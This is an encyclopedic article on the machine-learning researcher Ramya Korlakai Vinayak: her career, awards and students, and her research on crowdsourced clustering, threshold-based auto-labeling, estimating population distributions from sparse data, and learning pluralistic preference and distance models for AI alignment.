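# Ramya Korlakai Vinayak: career, research and the path to preference alignment

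## Education, appointments, awards and research group

Ramya Korlakai Vinayak is an electrical engineer and machine-learning researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. She studies how to draw reliable conclusions from data from people, such as online workers' labels for photographs, health surveys with only a few answers per person, or choices between two items. Since 2022 her group has published on learning the preferences of a whole population, and since 2024 it has applied that work to large AI models.

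The application matters because developers rarely release a large model straight after its first training on internet data. They first adjust it using a great many human judgments about which outputs are better. This is part of AI alignment, which Taylor Sorensen (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment*, a guest lecture at Stanford, described in a borrowed definition as the attempt to "make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values". Vinayak (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Personalized Reward Models for Pluralistic Alignment*, a talk at the University of Texas at Austin, asked "whose preference and values we are aligning it to". She objects that the prominent methods assume everyone wants the same thing. With PAL, a framework published in 2024 and 2025, her group tries to avoid that assumption.

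### Basic terms

Crowdsourcing means collecting labels or judgments from many non-experts, often for a small payment per answer. Many machine-learning systems need labeled examples to learn from, and experts are too few and too expensive to supply millions of them. But non-experts make mistakes, and there are some questions they can't answer. In *Focus on new faculty*, a 2020 UW–Madison interview, Vinayak gave the example of labeling dog pictures. People can easily tell a dog from a cat, but they may not know the breed. Asking them whether two pictured dogs are the same breed can be more manageable and yield better data.

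In a pairwise comparison, a person also sees two items, but chooses the one they prefer. For a chatbot, the items are two answers to the same request. Choosing between them is usually easier than scoring each out of ten, and it avoids the problem that people use the scale differently. In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe large collections of such comparisons as the data typically used for alignment.

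Comparisons cover only the outputs that people have seen. A reward model extends them to new outputs by scoring each one according to how much it predicts people will prefer it. Training raises the score of the chosen answer in each comparison relative to the rejected one, until the scores reproduce most of the choices in the data. Preference alignment is the wider job of adjusting a trained AI model so that its outputs match what people say they prefer. A common method is to train the model further toward outputs that the reward model scores highly.

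This works well enough when disagreement between people is just error. But suppose seventy users in a hundred really want short answers and thirty want thorough ones. A single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons, without knowing who made which, will score short answers higher, and the chatbot will then lean toward brevity with everybody. Collecting more comparisons from the same hundred people does not help the thirty, since it only makes the majority's preference clearer. Shapira, Xiong and Singh call the outcome "a single majoritarian compromise" in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* and warn that it can push minority perspectives aside.

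Pluralistic alignment represents people's differing preferences and values instead of one average. PAL does this by personalizing the reward model, which is difficult because the model has to learn each user's preferences and most users will answer only a few questions. Researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. In *Towards Plurality*, an April 2024 talk in Madison, Vinayak pointed to older work in psychology, social surveys and recommendation systems that learns preferences from comparison questions. Much of that work estimated only the average preference of a population because each person supplied so little data.

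### Education and appointments

Vinayak studied at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras from 2007 to 2011, earning a bachelor of technology degree with a major in electrical engineering and a minor in physics. Most of the exact dates for these early years come from Vinayak's curriculum vitae of about 2019, which also lists two prizes from 2011, one for the female student with the best academic record in the degree program and one for the student with the best results in humanities and social science courses.

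She then moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where she earned a master's degree in 2013 and a PhD in 2017, both in electrical engineering. Babak Hassibi supervised her doctoral thesis on graph clustering, which sorts items into groups using information about which pairs belong together. She turned to machine learning during these years, which a profile by the American Family Insurance Data Science Institute at UW–Madison attributes to her long-standing enthusiasm for mathematics and her curiosity about using data for predictions and decisions. Vinayak was a software engineering intern at Google in Mountain View from June to September 2014. At Caltech, she was also a teaching assistant for courses on stochastic processes, signal processing and algorithms, and served on the advisory board of a mentoring program for women from 2014 to 2016.

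In October 2017 Vinayak moved to Seattle to become a research associate at the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School. Her personal page describes the post as a postdoctoral position with Sham Kakade, a machine-learning theorist. She continued to work on crowdsourcing and took up a second subject. In a research summary on a University of Illinois page from this period, she asked how accurately one can estimate the way people differ when the population is very large but there are very few observations of each person. Between June and November 2019 she gave a talk called "Learning from Sparse Data" at eight universities, including Stanford, Columbia and Chicago.

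Vinayak joined UW–Madison in August 2020 as an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering. She is also affiliated with the departments of computer science and statistics. In an interview marking her arrival, she described the goal of her research as "theoretically grounded machine learning tools to make reliable inferences" from data that come from people. Crowley (2023) repeated this wording almost unchanged in *ECE Focus on Faculty*, a short university profile.

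The interview also includes the example of health officials who are considering free flu vaccines for a community and may know only whether each resident caught the flu in each of the past five years. Five yes-or-no answers are too few to estimate one resident's risk. An average over the whole community is easy to compute, but it hides differences by age and other factors. Vinayak argued that the right statistical tools make it possible to capture that variation and still make an informed decision for the population. Estimating one person's preferences from five choices between chatbot answers is difficult in much the same way, although chatbots did not come up in the interview.

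Crowley (2025), in *UW–Madison ECE Announces Newly Promoted and Tenured Faculty*, named five members of the department who received tenure that year, and Vinayak was not one of them. UW–Madison's faculty profile still listed her as Dugald C. Jackson Assistant Professor in August 2026, as did the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery on 24 November 2026, though university web pages sometimes lag behind promotions.

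### Awards and funding

Vinayak's first major award was the Schlumberger Foundation's Faculty for the Future fellowship, which supported her at Caltech from 2013 to 2015. The program funds women from developing and emerging economies who pursue advanced research in science and engineering abroad. In 2019 she took part by invitation in Rising Stars in EECS, a selective workshop for women in electrical engineering and computer science who are considering academic careers. Cornell's operations research department also invited her to its workshop for young researchers that year.

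The National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Vinayak a CAREER award in 2023. Purdue University's *13 Purdue Researchers Earn NSF Early Career Recognition* describes these awards as five-year grants and the foundation's most prestigious support for early-career faculty. Vinayak's award runs to 2028 and funds research on models that capture differences between people while still pooling their data, and it also includes teaching. In UW–Madison's *Vinayak will use CAREER Award to make machine learning models learn*, she announced course modules on learning from diverse data, a topic she said machine-learning courses rarely cover, and plans for more mentoring of students from underrepresented backgrounds in computer engineering.

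Vinayak was one of six assistant professors who received the Dugald C. Jackson Assistant Professorship at the department's ceremony on 3 December 2024 (Crowley, 2024, *Honoring Excellence*). The title honors the university's first professor of electrical engineering, who joined the faculty in 1891 (Crowley, 2026, *Six ECE faculty appointed to named professorships*). It did not change her rank, but named professorships at UW–Madison come with resources for research.

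Vinayak is a Discovery Fellow at the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery, an interdisciplinary research center on the Madison campus. Early in her time on the faculty, she also had support from American Family Insurance, which finances small data-science grants of $75,000 to $150,000 through the institute that bears its name. In July 2021, the American Family Insurance Data Science Institute's *American Family Funding Initiative awards third round of data science research funding* (2021) listed her as principal investigator of a project on crowdsourced clustering. The project set out to learn how people's ability to pick up and remember new concepts affects the quality and cost of their labels. This is relevant to an insurer because specialized applications need training data that ordinary crowdworkers have never seen before.

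### Students, teaching and collaborators

Vinayak advises doctoral students in electrical engineering and computer science, several jointly with a colleague. Daiwei Chen, the first author of PAL, began his PhD with her in 2023 after a first degree in psychology and a master's in systems engineering. He studies the reliability of large language models, including how their outputs narrow after alignment and how far their apparent confidence differs from their accuracy. He completed a research internship at LinkedIn in 2025. Yi (Reid) Chen, a doctoral student in electrical and computer engineering, works more on the group's older topics and has written papers on crowdsourced clustering as well as preferences.

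Vinayak and Yong Jae Lee advise Aniket Rege, a doctoral student in computer science who studies both differing preferences and demographically diverse generative models. Rege spent the summer of 2025 at Meta Reality Labs. Gokcan Tatli started a PhD under Vinayak and Robert Nowak and has written with both about learning people's preferences and how they judge similarity.

Harit Vishwakarma earned a PhD in computer science under Frederic Sala and Vinayak, studying from 2019 to 2025 according to his own page. By December 2026 he was a senior postdoctoral research fellow at Oxford, working with the statistician Yee Whye Teh. Heguang Lin, who studied computer science and mathematics at Madison as an undergraduate, co-wrote two papers with Vishwakarma and Vinayak and went on to a master's program at the University of Pennsylvania. Vinayak's page also lists Zennia Nie and Khoa Cao, both in computer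 science, as undergraduate members.

Vinayak has co-authors outside her research group. In *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, a talk at Stanford, Vinayak (2024) credited nine people with contributing to the preference research. They were four students (Daiwei Chen, Yi Chen, Rege and Tatli), Nowak, Zhi Wang, Geelon So, Gregory Canal and Blake Mason. The talk did not describe their positions, and co-authoring a paper does not prove that someone belonged to the group.

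Vinayak teaches courses closely related to her research. She has taught the graduate course Mathematical Foundations of Machine Learning repeatedly, most recently in spring 2026, and Matrix Methods in Machine Learning in her first semester and again in spring 2025. She also taught electrical engineering students Introduction to Random Signal Analysis and Statistics in the fall of 2022, 2023 and 2025. In fall 2021 she offered a special-topics course called Learning from Small Data.

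Of Vinayak's colleagues, Nowak has the broadest connection with her work. He holds two named professorships at Madison, one in electrical and computer engineering and one in data science, and has written with her on preferences since 2022. Daley (2022), in *Nowak and Vinayak part of grant to study cognitive finger prints*, reported that the NSF was funding a project on what makes individual minds and brains different, with the psychologist Tim Rogers as principal investigator and Vinayak, Nowak and the psychologist Brad Postle as co-investigators. Much research in that field assumes that people share one mental template and depart from it only slightly and at random. The investigators question that assumption, which resembles the one Vinayak objects to in AI alignment, using brain imaging, brain stimulation and new algorithms.

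Sala and Vinayak work together on a different question, when a machine can take over labeling from people without degrading the data. They published joint papers from 2022 to 2025, most with Vishwakarma as first author. In 2023, six years after Vinayak's doctorate, Hassibi also published a paper with Vinayak and Yi Chen on choosing which questions to ask crowdworkers.

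## Getting reliable data from non-experts

Vinayak's interest in asking whether two dogs are the same breed goes back to her Caltech thesis, *Graph Clustering* (Korlakai Vinayak, 2018), which she defended in August 2017. In it, she studied how to sort a whole collection into groups using only the answers to such questions. An expert can then name each group once instead of labeling every picture.

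Workers make mistakes, and asking them about every pair would cost too much, since even 473 pictures form 111,628 pairs. But the task has a right answer, because a dog belongs to one breed whatever a worker thinks. The methods in the thesis can therefore treat disagreement between workers as error.

### From answers to groups

Suppose workers judge ten of the 15 possible pairs among six pictures, where A, B and C show one breed and D, E and F show another. They correctly match A with B, B with C, D with E and E with F, but wrongly match C with D. They correctly call the other five pairs (A–E, A–F, B–D, B–F and C–F) different.

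If each picture is a point and each "same" answer is a line between two points, the answers form a graph. Here the graph is a chain from A to F. Following the lines would put all six pictures in one breed, which would contradict five "different" answers. Splitting the chain between C and D contradicts only one answer, and every other grouping contradicts at least two. The split also gives an answer for the five pairs that nobody judged, such as A and C.

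For larger collections, the thesis uses an adjacency matrix, a grid with one row and one column per picture. A cell is 1 if workers called the two pictures the same, 0 if they called them different, and blank if nobody asked about the pair. With complete and correct answers, the rows for A, B and C would be identical, as would those for D, E and F. The grid would then have two independent row patterns, called a rank of two. The rank of a perfect grid always equals the number of groups, which is usually far smaller than the number of pictures. Finding the groups therefore means finding a low-rank grid that differs from the workers' answers in as few cells as possible.

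Solving that problem exactly is out of reach for large collections. In 2014 Vinayak, Oymak and Hassibi, in *Graph Clustering With Missing Data*, analyzed an approximation that computers can solve efficiently. (Samet Oymak, a labmate at Caltech, had introduced Vinayak to graph clustering.) The approximation is a convex program, an optimization problem in which any solution that small changes cannot improve is also the best one overall. It splits the observed grid A into a part L for the groups and a part S for the errors:

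minimize ‖L‖\* + λ‖S‖₁, where L + S = A on the judged pairs and every entry of L lies between 0 and 1.

The first term, the nuclear norm, is the sum of L's singular values and is a proxy for its rank. The second is the sum of the sizes of the errors. The number λ sets how heavily errors are penalized relative to a more complicated group structure. Cells without an answer are left out of both the errors and the constraint on A, so the program can fill them with whatever values keep L simple.

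### How large a group has to be

To prove when this works, the 2014 paper assumes a simple model of the crowd. Workers say "same" with probability p for two pictures from the same group and with a lower probability q for two from different groups. Each pair is judged with probability r, and the answers are independent. Real workers are less regular, but the model makes it possible to calculate what the program can tolerate. Earlier results contained unknown constants, so it was hard to say how large a group needed to be in practice.

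The program above needs p to be greater than one half. In a sparser group, treating the "same" answers as errors incurs a smaller penalty than filling in the missing ones, and in a large collection the program returns an empty grid. Vinayak and colleagues also analyzed an improved version that only needs p to be greater than q. It requires the user to estimate how many pairs fall inside groups, although the results did not seem very sensitive to this estimate. In simulations with 600 items in three equal groups, the simple program began to succeed once p passed 0.5, and the improved one at about 0.35.

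When all groups are small relative to the collection, the improved program recovers them exactly, with high probability, if the smallest has more members than

2√n / (p − q) × √((1/r − 1 + q)(1 − q)),

where n is the number of items. Suppose there are 10,000 pictures and workers say "same" for 80% of matching pairs and 20% of the others. If they judge every pair, the smallest group needs about 133 pictures. If they judge one pair in ten, it needs about 900. A rare breed with 50 pictures has no guarantee in either case, and adding more pictures of other breeds makes matters worse, because the required size grows with the square root of the collection. For the simple program the paper also proved conditions under which it fails, so the trouble with small or sparse groups is more than a weakness of the proof.

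Vinayak and her coauthors then tried both programs on answers from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers judged 15% of the pairs among 473 pictures of Norfolk terriers, toy poodles and Bouviers des Flandres, and got 23.5% of those wrong. K-means, a standard clustering method, misplaced 193 pictures when applied directly to the answers, 74 after the simple program had cleaned up the grid, and 34 after the improved program had done so.

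These results are better than the theory guarantees. At this experiment's error rates, the theorem guarantees perfect recovery only for groups of more than 200 pictures, and the three breeds had between 150 and 172. Recovery here was not perfect, however, since 34 pictures were misplaced.

### Pairs or triples

Besides improving the algorithm, researchers can deal with wrong answers by changing the question. *Crowdsourced Clustering* (Vinayak and Hassibi, 2016) tried this by showing people three pictures and asking which belong together (a "triangle" query), instead of showing them two (an "edge" query).

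For pictures B, C and D in the example above, a worker has five possible answers: all three are the same breed, all three are different, or exactly one pair matches (B and C, B and D, or C and D). Asking about each pair separately would allow eight combinations of yes-or-no answers, three of them contradictory, such as B matching C and C matching D while B and D differ. A worker who sees all three pictures at once can't give such an answer, and someone inclined to match C with D also has to consider whether B is the same breed.

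Triples can improve the data even if workers get them wrong as often as pairs, because many wrong answers to a triple still get one or two of its three pairs right. Suppose one answer in five is wrong for both kinds of question, and a wrong answer to a triple is equally likely to be any of the other four possible answers. In the thesis's simplest model, the error rate then falls from 20% to 15% for pairs that belong together and to 10% for pairs that don't.

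But a triple takes more effort, so comparing equal numbers of questions would be unfair. Where the researchers had a mathematical model of the answers, they measured the effort of a question by its entropy, the average amount of information in the reply. A triple conveys more information than a pair but less than three separate pairs, because its three judgments depend on one another. With real workers, they used response time instead. Korlakai Vinayak reports averages of 8.4 seconds for a pair of dogs and 11.7 for a triple, and 8.3 seconds for a pair of birds and 12.1 for a triple. A triple took about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as a pair and produced three judgments.

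The dog test used the same three breeds as in 2014. The bird test used 342 pictures, 292 of five species and 50 of assorted others. Each worker answered either 30 questions about pairs or 20 about triples.

| Pictures and question | Workers | Distinct pairs judged | Judgments wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, pairs | 300 | 8,630 | 25.2% |
| Dogs, triples | 320 | 17,626 | 20.0% |
| Birds, pairs | 300 | 8,319 | 14.8% |
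| Birds, triples | 285 | 14,773 | 11.4% |

For the dogs, both rows represent about 21 hours of answering time. Triples yielded twice as many judgments in that time, and the judgments were more accurate. Most of the improvement came from fewer false matches. Workers matched Norfolk terriers with toy poodles 19% of the time in pairs and 11% in triples, while correct matches between Norfolk terriers fell slightly, from 76% to 71%.

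Triples also improved the groups. The thesis measures the distance between the computed and true groups by variation of information, which is zero when they are identical. With the improved convex program, this distance fell from 0.52 with pairs to 0.23 with triples for dogs, and from 1.04 to 0.91 for birds. More data can't be the whole explanation, because triples still gave better groups in both tests when the thesis used only about half the workers to match the number of judged pairs in the pair experiment.

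The NIPS reviewers of *Crowdsourced Clustering* (2016) were divided. One complained that the paper gave no reference for its rule of thumb that a triple costs 1.5 times as much as a pair, and asked what would happen if triples were much more expensive. Another objected that the paper ignored differences in workers' ability and bias. The response times answer the cost question for pictures of dogs and birds, but the ratio could be different for pictures that take longer to compare. The thesis extends the recovery guarantee to triples, but because one worker's three judgments about a triple are not independent, the guarantee requires larger groups for the same number and accuracy of judgments.

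In *Tensor-Based Crowdsourced Clustering via Triangle Queries* (2017), Vinayak, Zrnic and Hassibi kept each answer whole in a three-way array, or tensor. They coded the five possible answers so that the array's rank again equals the number of groups. In simulations, this method usually produced better groups than splitting each answer into three pairs, but they did not test it with real workers.

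### Small groups and shared mistakes

All these experiments used random pairs or triples, which is inefficient when a group is small because few random questions will involve two of its members. The thesis also proposes an active method that chooses questions based on earlier answers. It repeats comparisons until the margin of error, which shrinks as answers come in, is small enough to determine where an item belongs. Korlakai Vinayak proves that the method finds every group, whatever its size, as long as workers do better than guessing.

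Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to nK/Δ², where n is the number of items, K is the number of groups and Δ is how far the workers' accuracy exceeds 50%. If Δ halves, the bound quadruples. Having more groups can also require more questions, because a new item may need to be compared with each group.

The bird data contain a case that breaks the condition about guessing. Workers called least terns and Arctic terns the same species about 66% of the time when they saw pairs, and 62% when they saw triples. Asking more people the same question only makes the wrong answer look more certain. None of the clustering methods found more than four groups among the five species, most likely because they merged the terns. Going from 8,600 to 14,773 judgments from triples didn't improve the convex program's result for birds. Averaging reduces the effect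 of scattered mistakes, but most workers shared this one, so fixing it would take a better question or someone who knows terns.

### Letting a model label the rest

Even with well-chosen questions, people still have thousands of answers to give. They can also save effort by labeling part of a collection and letting a model label the rest. Vinayak supervised an undergraduate project on "active labeling systems" at the University of Washington, then pursued the idea at Wisconsin with Sala and Vishwakarma.

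Commercial services such as Amazon's SageMaker Ground Truth already offered automatic labeling but disclosed little about how it worked. Errors in the resulting datasets can do lasting damage because people often keep using a dataset long after the model that labeled it is obsolete. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022) investigated when such labels are reliable. They did not invent the method and said explicitly that they weren't promoting it over the alternatives.

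Threshold-based auto-labeling works in rounds. People label a small batch of examples, and the system trains a model on it. The model then predicts a label for every remaining example, with a confidence score. To decide which labels to accept, the system uses validation data, a separate random sample that people have also labeled. It finds the lowest confidence score above which the model's error rate, plus a safety margin, stays within a chosen limit. The system accepts the model's labels above that threshold and removes those examples from the pool. In the next round, people label another batch from the remaining examples. The model is trained only on human labels, so its own labeling errors never enter the training data.

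The analysis found that a poor model can still label a lot of data well. In one example, two classes of points lie on two concentric circles, and the model can only draw straight lines. Even the best line gets half the points wrong. But a line can cut off an arc of the outer circle, and every point on that arc belongs to one class. The system labels that arc, removes it and draws a new line for the remaining points. With a 1% error limit, it labeled nearly all the points correctly. Training one model as well as possible and accepting only its confident predictions covered about 25% of the points.

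The drawback is that the guarantee in the paper can require many human-checked validation examples. The number needed per round grows with the inverse square of the error the user is willing to add, so lowering that error from 5% to 1% takes 25 times as many. The system also discards validation examples from regions it has finished labeling, which leaves fewer for later rounds. In some cases people may have to check so many examples that automatic labeling saves little work. A user who checks fewer can still run the system, but has much less reason to trust the threshold.

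Auto-labeling also depends on the confidence scores, and neural networks often give high scores to wrong answers. In *Pearls from Pebbles*, Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed how badly auto-labeling can fail as a result, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on 4,000 images, reaching 55% accuracy, and ran one round of auto-labeling with a 5% error limit.

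| Confidence score | Share of data labeled | Errors among those labels |
|---|---|---|
| Network's ordinary score | 2.9% | 10% |
| After temperature scaling | 4.9% | 14% |
| Colander | 50% | 3.4% |

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, aims to make a score of 80% mean that the model is right about 80% of the time. Colander, the paper's method, instead aims directly to separate right answers from wrong ones. It trains a small second network on the last two layers of the original one, with an objective that favors accepting more labels and penalizes errors among them. In the experiments, Colander labeled up to 60% more data than the alternatives with the same amount of human-labeled data, and kept errors below 5%.

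Even with this gain, people still have to check examples, because Colander learns from one part of the validation data and needs the other part to set the threshold. Since the validation examples come from the same pool as the data to be labeled, they offer little protection when a model later receives a different kind of input. Vinayak, Vishwakarma and Heguang Lin studied how to detect such unfamiliar inputs in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, presented at the AISTATS conference in 2024.

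Both auto-labeling papers assume that the human labels are always correct. That is reasonable if experts do the checking, but the Mechanical Turk workers got 11% to 25% of their comparisons wrong. If people like them supplied the validation data, a 5% error limit would mean little, because the answers used to check the model would be wrong more often than that.

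## Estimating how people differ from few answers each

As a postdoctoral researcher, Vinayak studied how to measure real differences between people, such as their risk of catching the flu or their taste in films, from only a few observations of each person. When crowdworkers disagree about a dog's breed, by contrast, at least one of them is wrong.

### Many people, few observations

Suppose everyone in a town has a 50% chance of catching the flu in any winter, and health officials have records for two winters. About a quarter of the residents will have avoided the flu both times, half will have caught it once, and a quarter will have caught it twice. The obvious estimate of a resident's risk is the share of winters in which they fell ill, which is 0, 0.5 or 1. A plot of these estimates will appear to show that a quarter of residents are safe and a quarter are very vulnerable, although everyone's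 risk is the same. Adding residents doesn't help, because the share in each of these false groups only gets closer to 25%.

The psychometrician Frederic Lord studied this problem in the 1960s to learn how ability varied among people who had each answered only a few test questions. Statisticians had long used a method called maximum likelihood for it, but nobody had worked out how accurate the result was until Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) did in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*. Her coauthors were Weihao Kong and Gregory Valiant at Stanford and Sham Kakade, her postdoctoral adviser.

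Maximum likelihood doesn't estimate each resident's risk separately. It considers every possible distribution of risk across the town and picks the one that makes the whole set of records most probable. If each person has t observations, it chooses the distribution Q to

maximize n₀ log h₀(Q) + n₁ log h₁(Q) + … + nₜ log hₜ(Q),

where nₛ is the number of people who fell ill s times and hₛ(Q) is the share who should have done so if Q is correct. Like the clustering programs, this is a convex problem that computers can solve efficiently, and it has no settings to tune.

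The naive estimate does badly by this standard. If a quarter of the town really had a risk of 0, half had 0.5 and a quarter had 1, then 37.5% of residents would have escaped both winters, 25% would have fallen ill once and 37.5% twice. The recorded shares are 25%, 50% and 25%. Only a distribution in which everybody's risk is 0.5 predicts those figures exactly, so it is the maximum likelihood estimate. In a real sample the shares will differ slightly from the predicted ones, and the method returns the distribution that fits them best.

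Two winters are not always enough, however. In a town where risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a third of residents will never fall ill in two winters, a third will fall ill once and a third twice. The same split occurs in a town where half the residents have a risk of about 21% and the other half about 79%. However many residents there are, telling these towns apart requires more observations of each person.

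Vinayak and colleagues measure the error by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. In the first town, the naive estimate has an error of 0.25, because the estimates for half the residents are off by 0.5. In general, its error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, however many people there are. The error of maximum likelihood is at most of order 1/t, as long as t is below a constant times log N, where N is the number of people. Halving the error then takes about twice as many observations per person, compared with four times as many for the naive estimate.

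For larger t, the error is of order 1/√(t log N). Ignoring constants, that is still about 3.7 times smaller than the naive error for a million people. The proof covers t up to roughly N^(2/9), or about 21 observations each for a million people, and the paper conjectures that the result holds well beyond that. Kevin Tian, Kong and Valiant had achieved the 1/t rate in 2017 with another method, but it stops working once t grows beyond order log N.

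No method can improve on these rates in the worst case, except by a constant factor. With five winters of records, for example, any method has an expected error of more than 1/(4 × 5), or five percentage points, for some towns, however large. Officials with a perfect estimate of the distribution would still know only how many residents are at high risk, not which ones. That may be enough to decide whether to fund free vaccines, but not whom to call first.

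Sparse data can also exaggerate change when an event alters how much data each person produces, as Cadamuro, Vinayak and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Illusion of Change*. In a large set of phone-call records from Afghanistan, the usual methods substantially overestimated the effect of a violent event on the diversity of people's social contacts, and the corrected estimate was much smaller.

Vinayak's 2020 paper with Jennifer Brennan and Kevin Jamieson applies the same approach beyond people, to experiments that test many possible effects at once. A cheap pilot experiment may be too small to identify which effects are real, but it can still show how large effects tend to be, and so how many discoveries a bigger experiment would make. They tried the method on data from a gene-knockout experiment on influenza in fruit flies.

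### One answer per person

At Wisconsin, Vinayak and her students studied what can be learned about a population's preferences when each person answers only one question. A flu record gives a direct yes or no about what is being studied, but researchers can learn little from a choice between two items without a model of how people choose.

They used the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. In this model, items and people occupy the same space, and a person prefers whichever item is nearer to their ideal point. Suppose chatbot answers differ only in length. Someone whose ideal is 250 words will prefer a 300-word answer to either a 100-word or a 500-word one. A model in which that person always prefers longer answers, or always prefers shorter ones, can't account for both choices.

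One choice reveals very little about a person. If someone chooses a 300-word answer over a 100-word one, we learn only that their ideal length is above the midpoint of 200 words. With more features, such as formality as well as length, the midpoint becomes a line or a higher-dimensional surface, and locating the person's ideal takes many more questions.

Tatli, Nowak and Vinayak (2022), in *Learning Preference Distributions From Distance Measurements*, started with an easier question, in which people report how far an item is from their ideal. If a sauce comes in seven strengths, someone who says that strength 4 is three steps from their ideal could want either 1 or 7. But someone who says that strength 3 is four steps away must want 7, because the scale doesn't go below 1. If one random group answers about strength 4 and another about strength 3, the share of the second group who answer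 "four steps" gives the share of people who want 7. Subtracting that from the share of the first group who answer "three steps" gives the share who want 1.

The paper proves that any two items are enough to recover the whole distribution on such a scale, even though each person answers about only one of them. The result also holds for noisy answers if the pattern of noise is known and does not make the positions impossible to recover. However, most people would struggle to say how many steps a film or an essay is from their ideal.

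Tatli, Chen and Vinayak therefore used ordinary choices between two items in *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024). If items differ along one dimension, a single choice per person is still enough to find the share of people whose ideal falls in each interval between the midpoints of the compared pairs. Suppose 30% of one group prefer 100 words to 300, and 75% of another group prefer 300 to 500. Then 30% of the population have an ideal length below 200 words and 75% have one below 400, so 45% have one between 200 and 400. In simulations, the estimates improved as the number of people per question rose from 100 to 100,000.

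With two or more dimensions this generally fails. Suppose half of one group prefer short answers to long ones, and half of another group prefer formal answers to informal ones. The people who want short answers may be the same people who want formal ones, they may be exactly the people who don't, or the two tastes may be unrelated. All three populations produce the same data. Asking more people one question each will never show which is the case, but asking the same people both questions would.

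Asking more kinds of question doesn't solve the problem either. In two dimensions, three comparisons can divide the space into seven regions but provide only four independent equations for the shares of people in them. Further comparisons add regions faster than they add equations.

The data still limit what is possible. If 70% prefer short answers and 80% prefer formal ones, then between 50% and 70% must want both. To get a single estimate, Tatli and colleagues assume that neighboring regions contain similar densities of people. This is plausible for many populations, but if it is wrong, some of the resulting error can remain no matter how many people answer. The assumption fits poorly when a population is split into two sharply separated camps, which is when knowing the distribution might matter most.

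### Learning a distance that people share

The examples so far assume a known way to measure distance, which determines whether an answer that is 100 words too long is worse than one that is slightly too formal. If the features have the wrong weights, the model will predict the wrong choices even for someone whose ideal point is known.

Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, learn the distance and the ideal points together. Vinayak and Nowak were among the authors. The method assumes that people want different things but agree on how similar items are. The squared distance between an item x and a user's ideal point u is

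(x − u)ᵀM(x − u),

where x and u are lists of feature values and M is a symmetric square grid of numbers. The numbers on its diagonal weight the individual features, and the others allow features to interact. Everybody shares M, while each user has their own u. If M gives length a weight of 4 and formality a weight of 1, with no interaction, then one unit of length counts for as much distance as two units of formality.

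Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, had developed a method for a single user that alternates between estimating the distance and the ideal point. The difficulty is that the two unknowns multiply each other. Canal and colleagues avoid this by replacing u with v = −2Mu. The difference between a user's squared distances to items x and y is then

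xᵀMx − yᵀMy + (x − y)ᵀv.

M and v are now only added together, so each exact measurement of this difference gives one linear equation. Counting the unknowns therefore gives the minimum number of measurements needed.

With 10 dimensions, M has 10 × 11 / 2 = 55 separate entries, and each ideal point has 10 coordinates. A user alone would have to supply 65 measurements. For 100 users together there are 55 + 100 × 10 = 1,055 unknowns, or 10.55 per user. The same calculation for other sizes shows how much pooling can save:

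| Dimensions | Users | Entries in M | Measurements per user, pooled | Measurements for one user alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 6 | 3.1 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 55 | 10.55 | 65 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5,050 | 105 | 5,150 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 500,500 | 1,050 | 501,500 |

These minimums apply only if the items are varied enough, with at least 66 for 10 dimensions, and each answer reveals exactly how much closer one item is than the other. Real people only say which item they prefer, and they are sometimes inconsistent. Canal and colleagues prove that the number of such answers needed for good predictions grows in the same way, apart from logarithmic factors, but the actual number will be larger.

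The smallest case in the table matches their test on real preferences. In an existing dataset, 48 people had compared every pair of 37 colors in both orders, giving 1,332 answers each. Three numbers give each color's lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. The researchers trained on up to 300 answers per person and tested predictions on the other 1,032, repeating this with 30 random splits.

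A learned shared distance predicted choices markedly better than ordinary distance in the color space. The designers of that space meant equal distances to look like equal differences in color, so if M represented only how people see colors, learning it should have helped little. But the learned distance depended mostly on lightness. It seems to describe which differences matter when people choose, which need not be the differences they notice most.

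A shared M predicted slightly better than a separate M for each person when there were fewer than 20 answers per person. With many answers, the separate versions predicted better. Pooling has little to add in three dimensions, since each person has only nine unknowns. But the result also suggests that the 48 people did not weigh the features in exactly the same way.

### When people answer too few questions

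In the table, the pooled number never falls below the number of dimensions, however many users there are. This is a serious obstacle with modern AI models, which often represent a text or an image by hundreds or thousands of numbers, because few people will answer 1,000 questions about their taste. Could researchers still learn the shared distance from a huge crowd if they gave up on finding anyone's ideal point?

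Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) prove in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that if no user makes more comparisons than there are dimensions, nothing can be learned about M, even from infinitely many users. This holds for almost any finite set of items, even if each answer gives the exact difference in squared distance.

The equation above shows why. If a user gives ten exact answers in ten dimensions, then for any M, each answer is an equation in the ten coordinates of v. Ten independent equations in ten unknowns always have a solution, so every possible M fits this user perfectly. Each additional user adds ten answers but also ten unknowns, so more users provide no information about M. In the earlier count of 10.55 measurements per user, all the information about M comes from the 0.55 beyond the first ten.

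Structure in the data can get around the limit. Canal and colleagues had already shown that if only a few directions in the space affect anyone's choices, the number of answers each user needs for good predictions can depend on the number of those directions rather than the total number of dimensions. Wang and colleagues look for structure in the items. Suppose ten numbers describe each film, but horror films differ from one another only along one line through that space, and comedies only along another. One coordinate then describes a person's taste among horror films, wherever their ideal point is. One more unknown describes how M measures distance along the line. Two exact comparisons per user can then be enough, and different users can compare different kinds of film.

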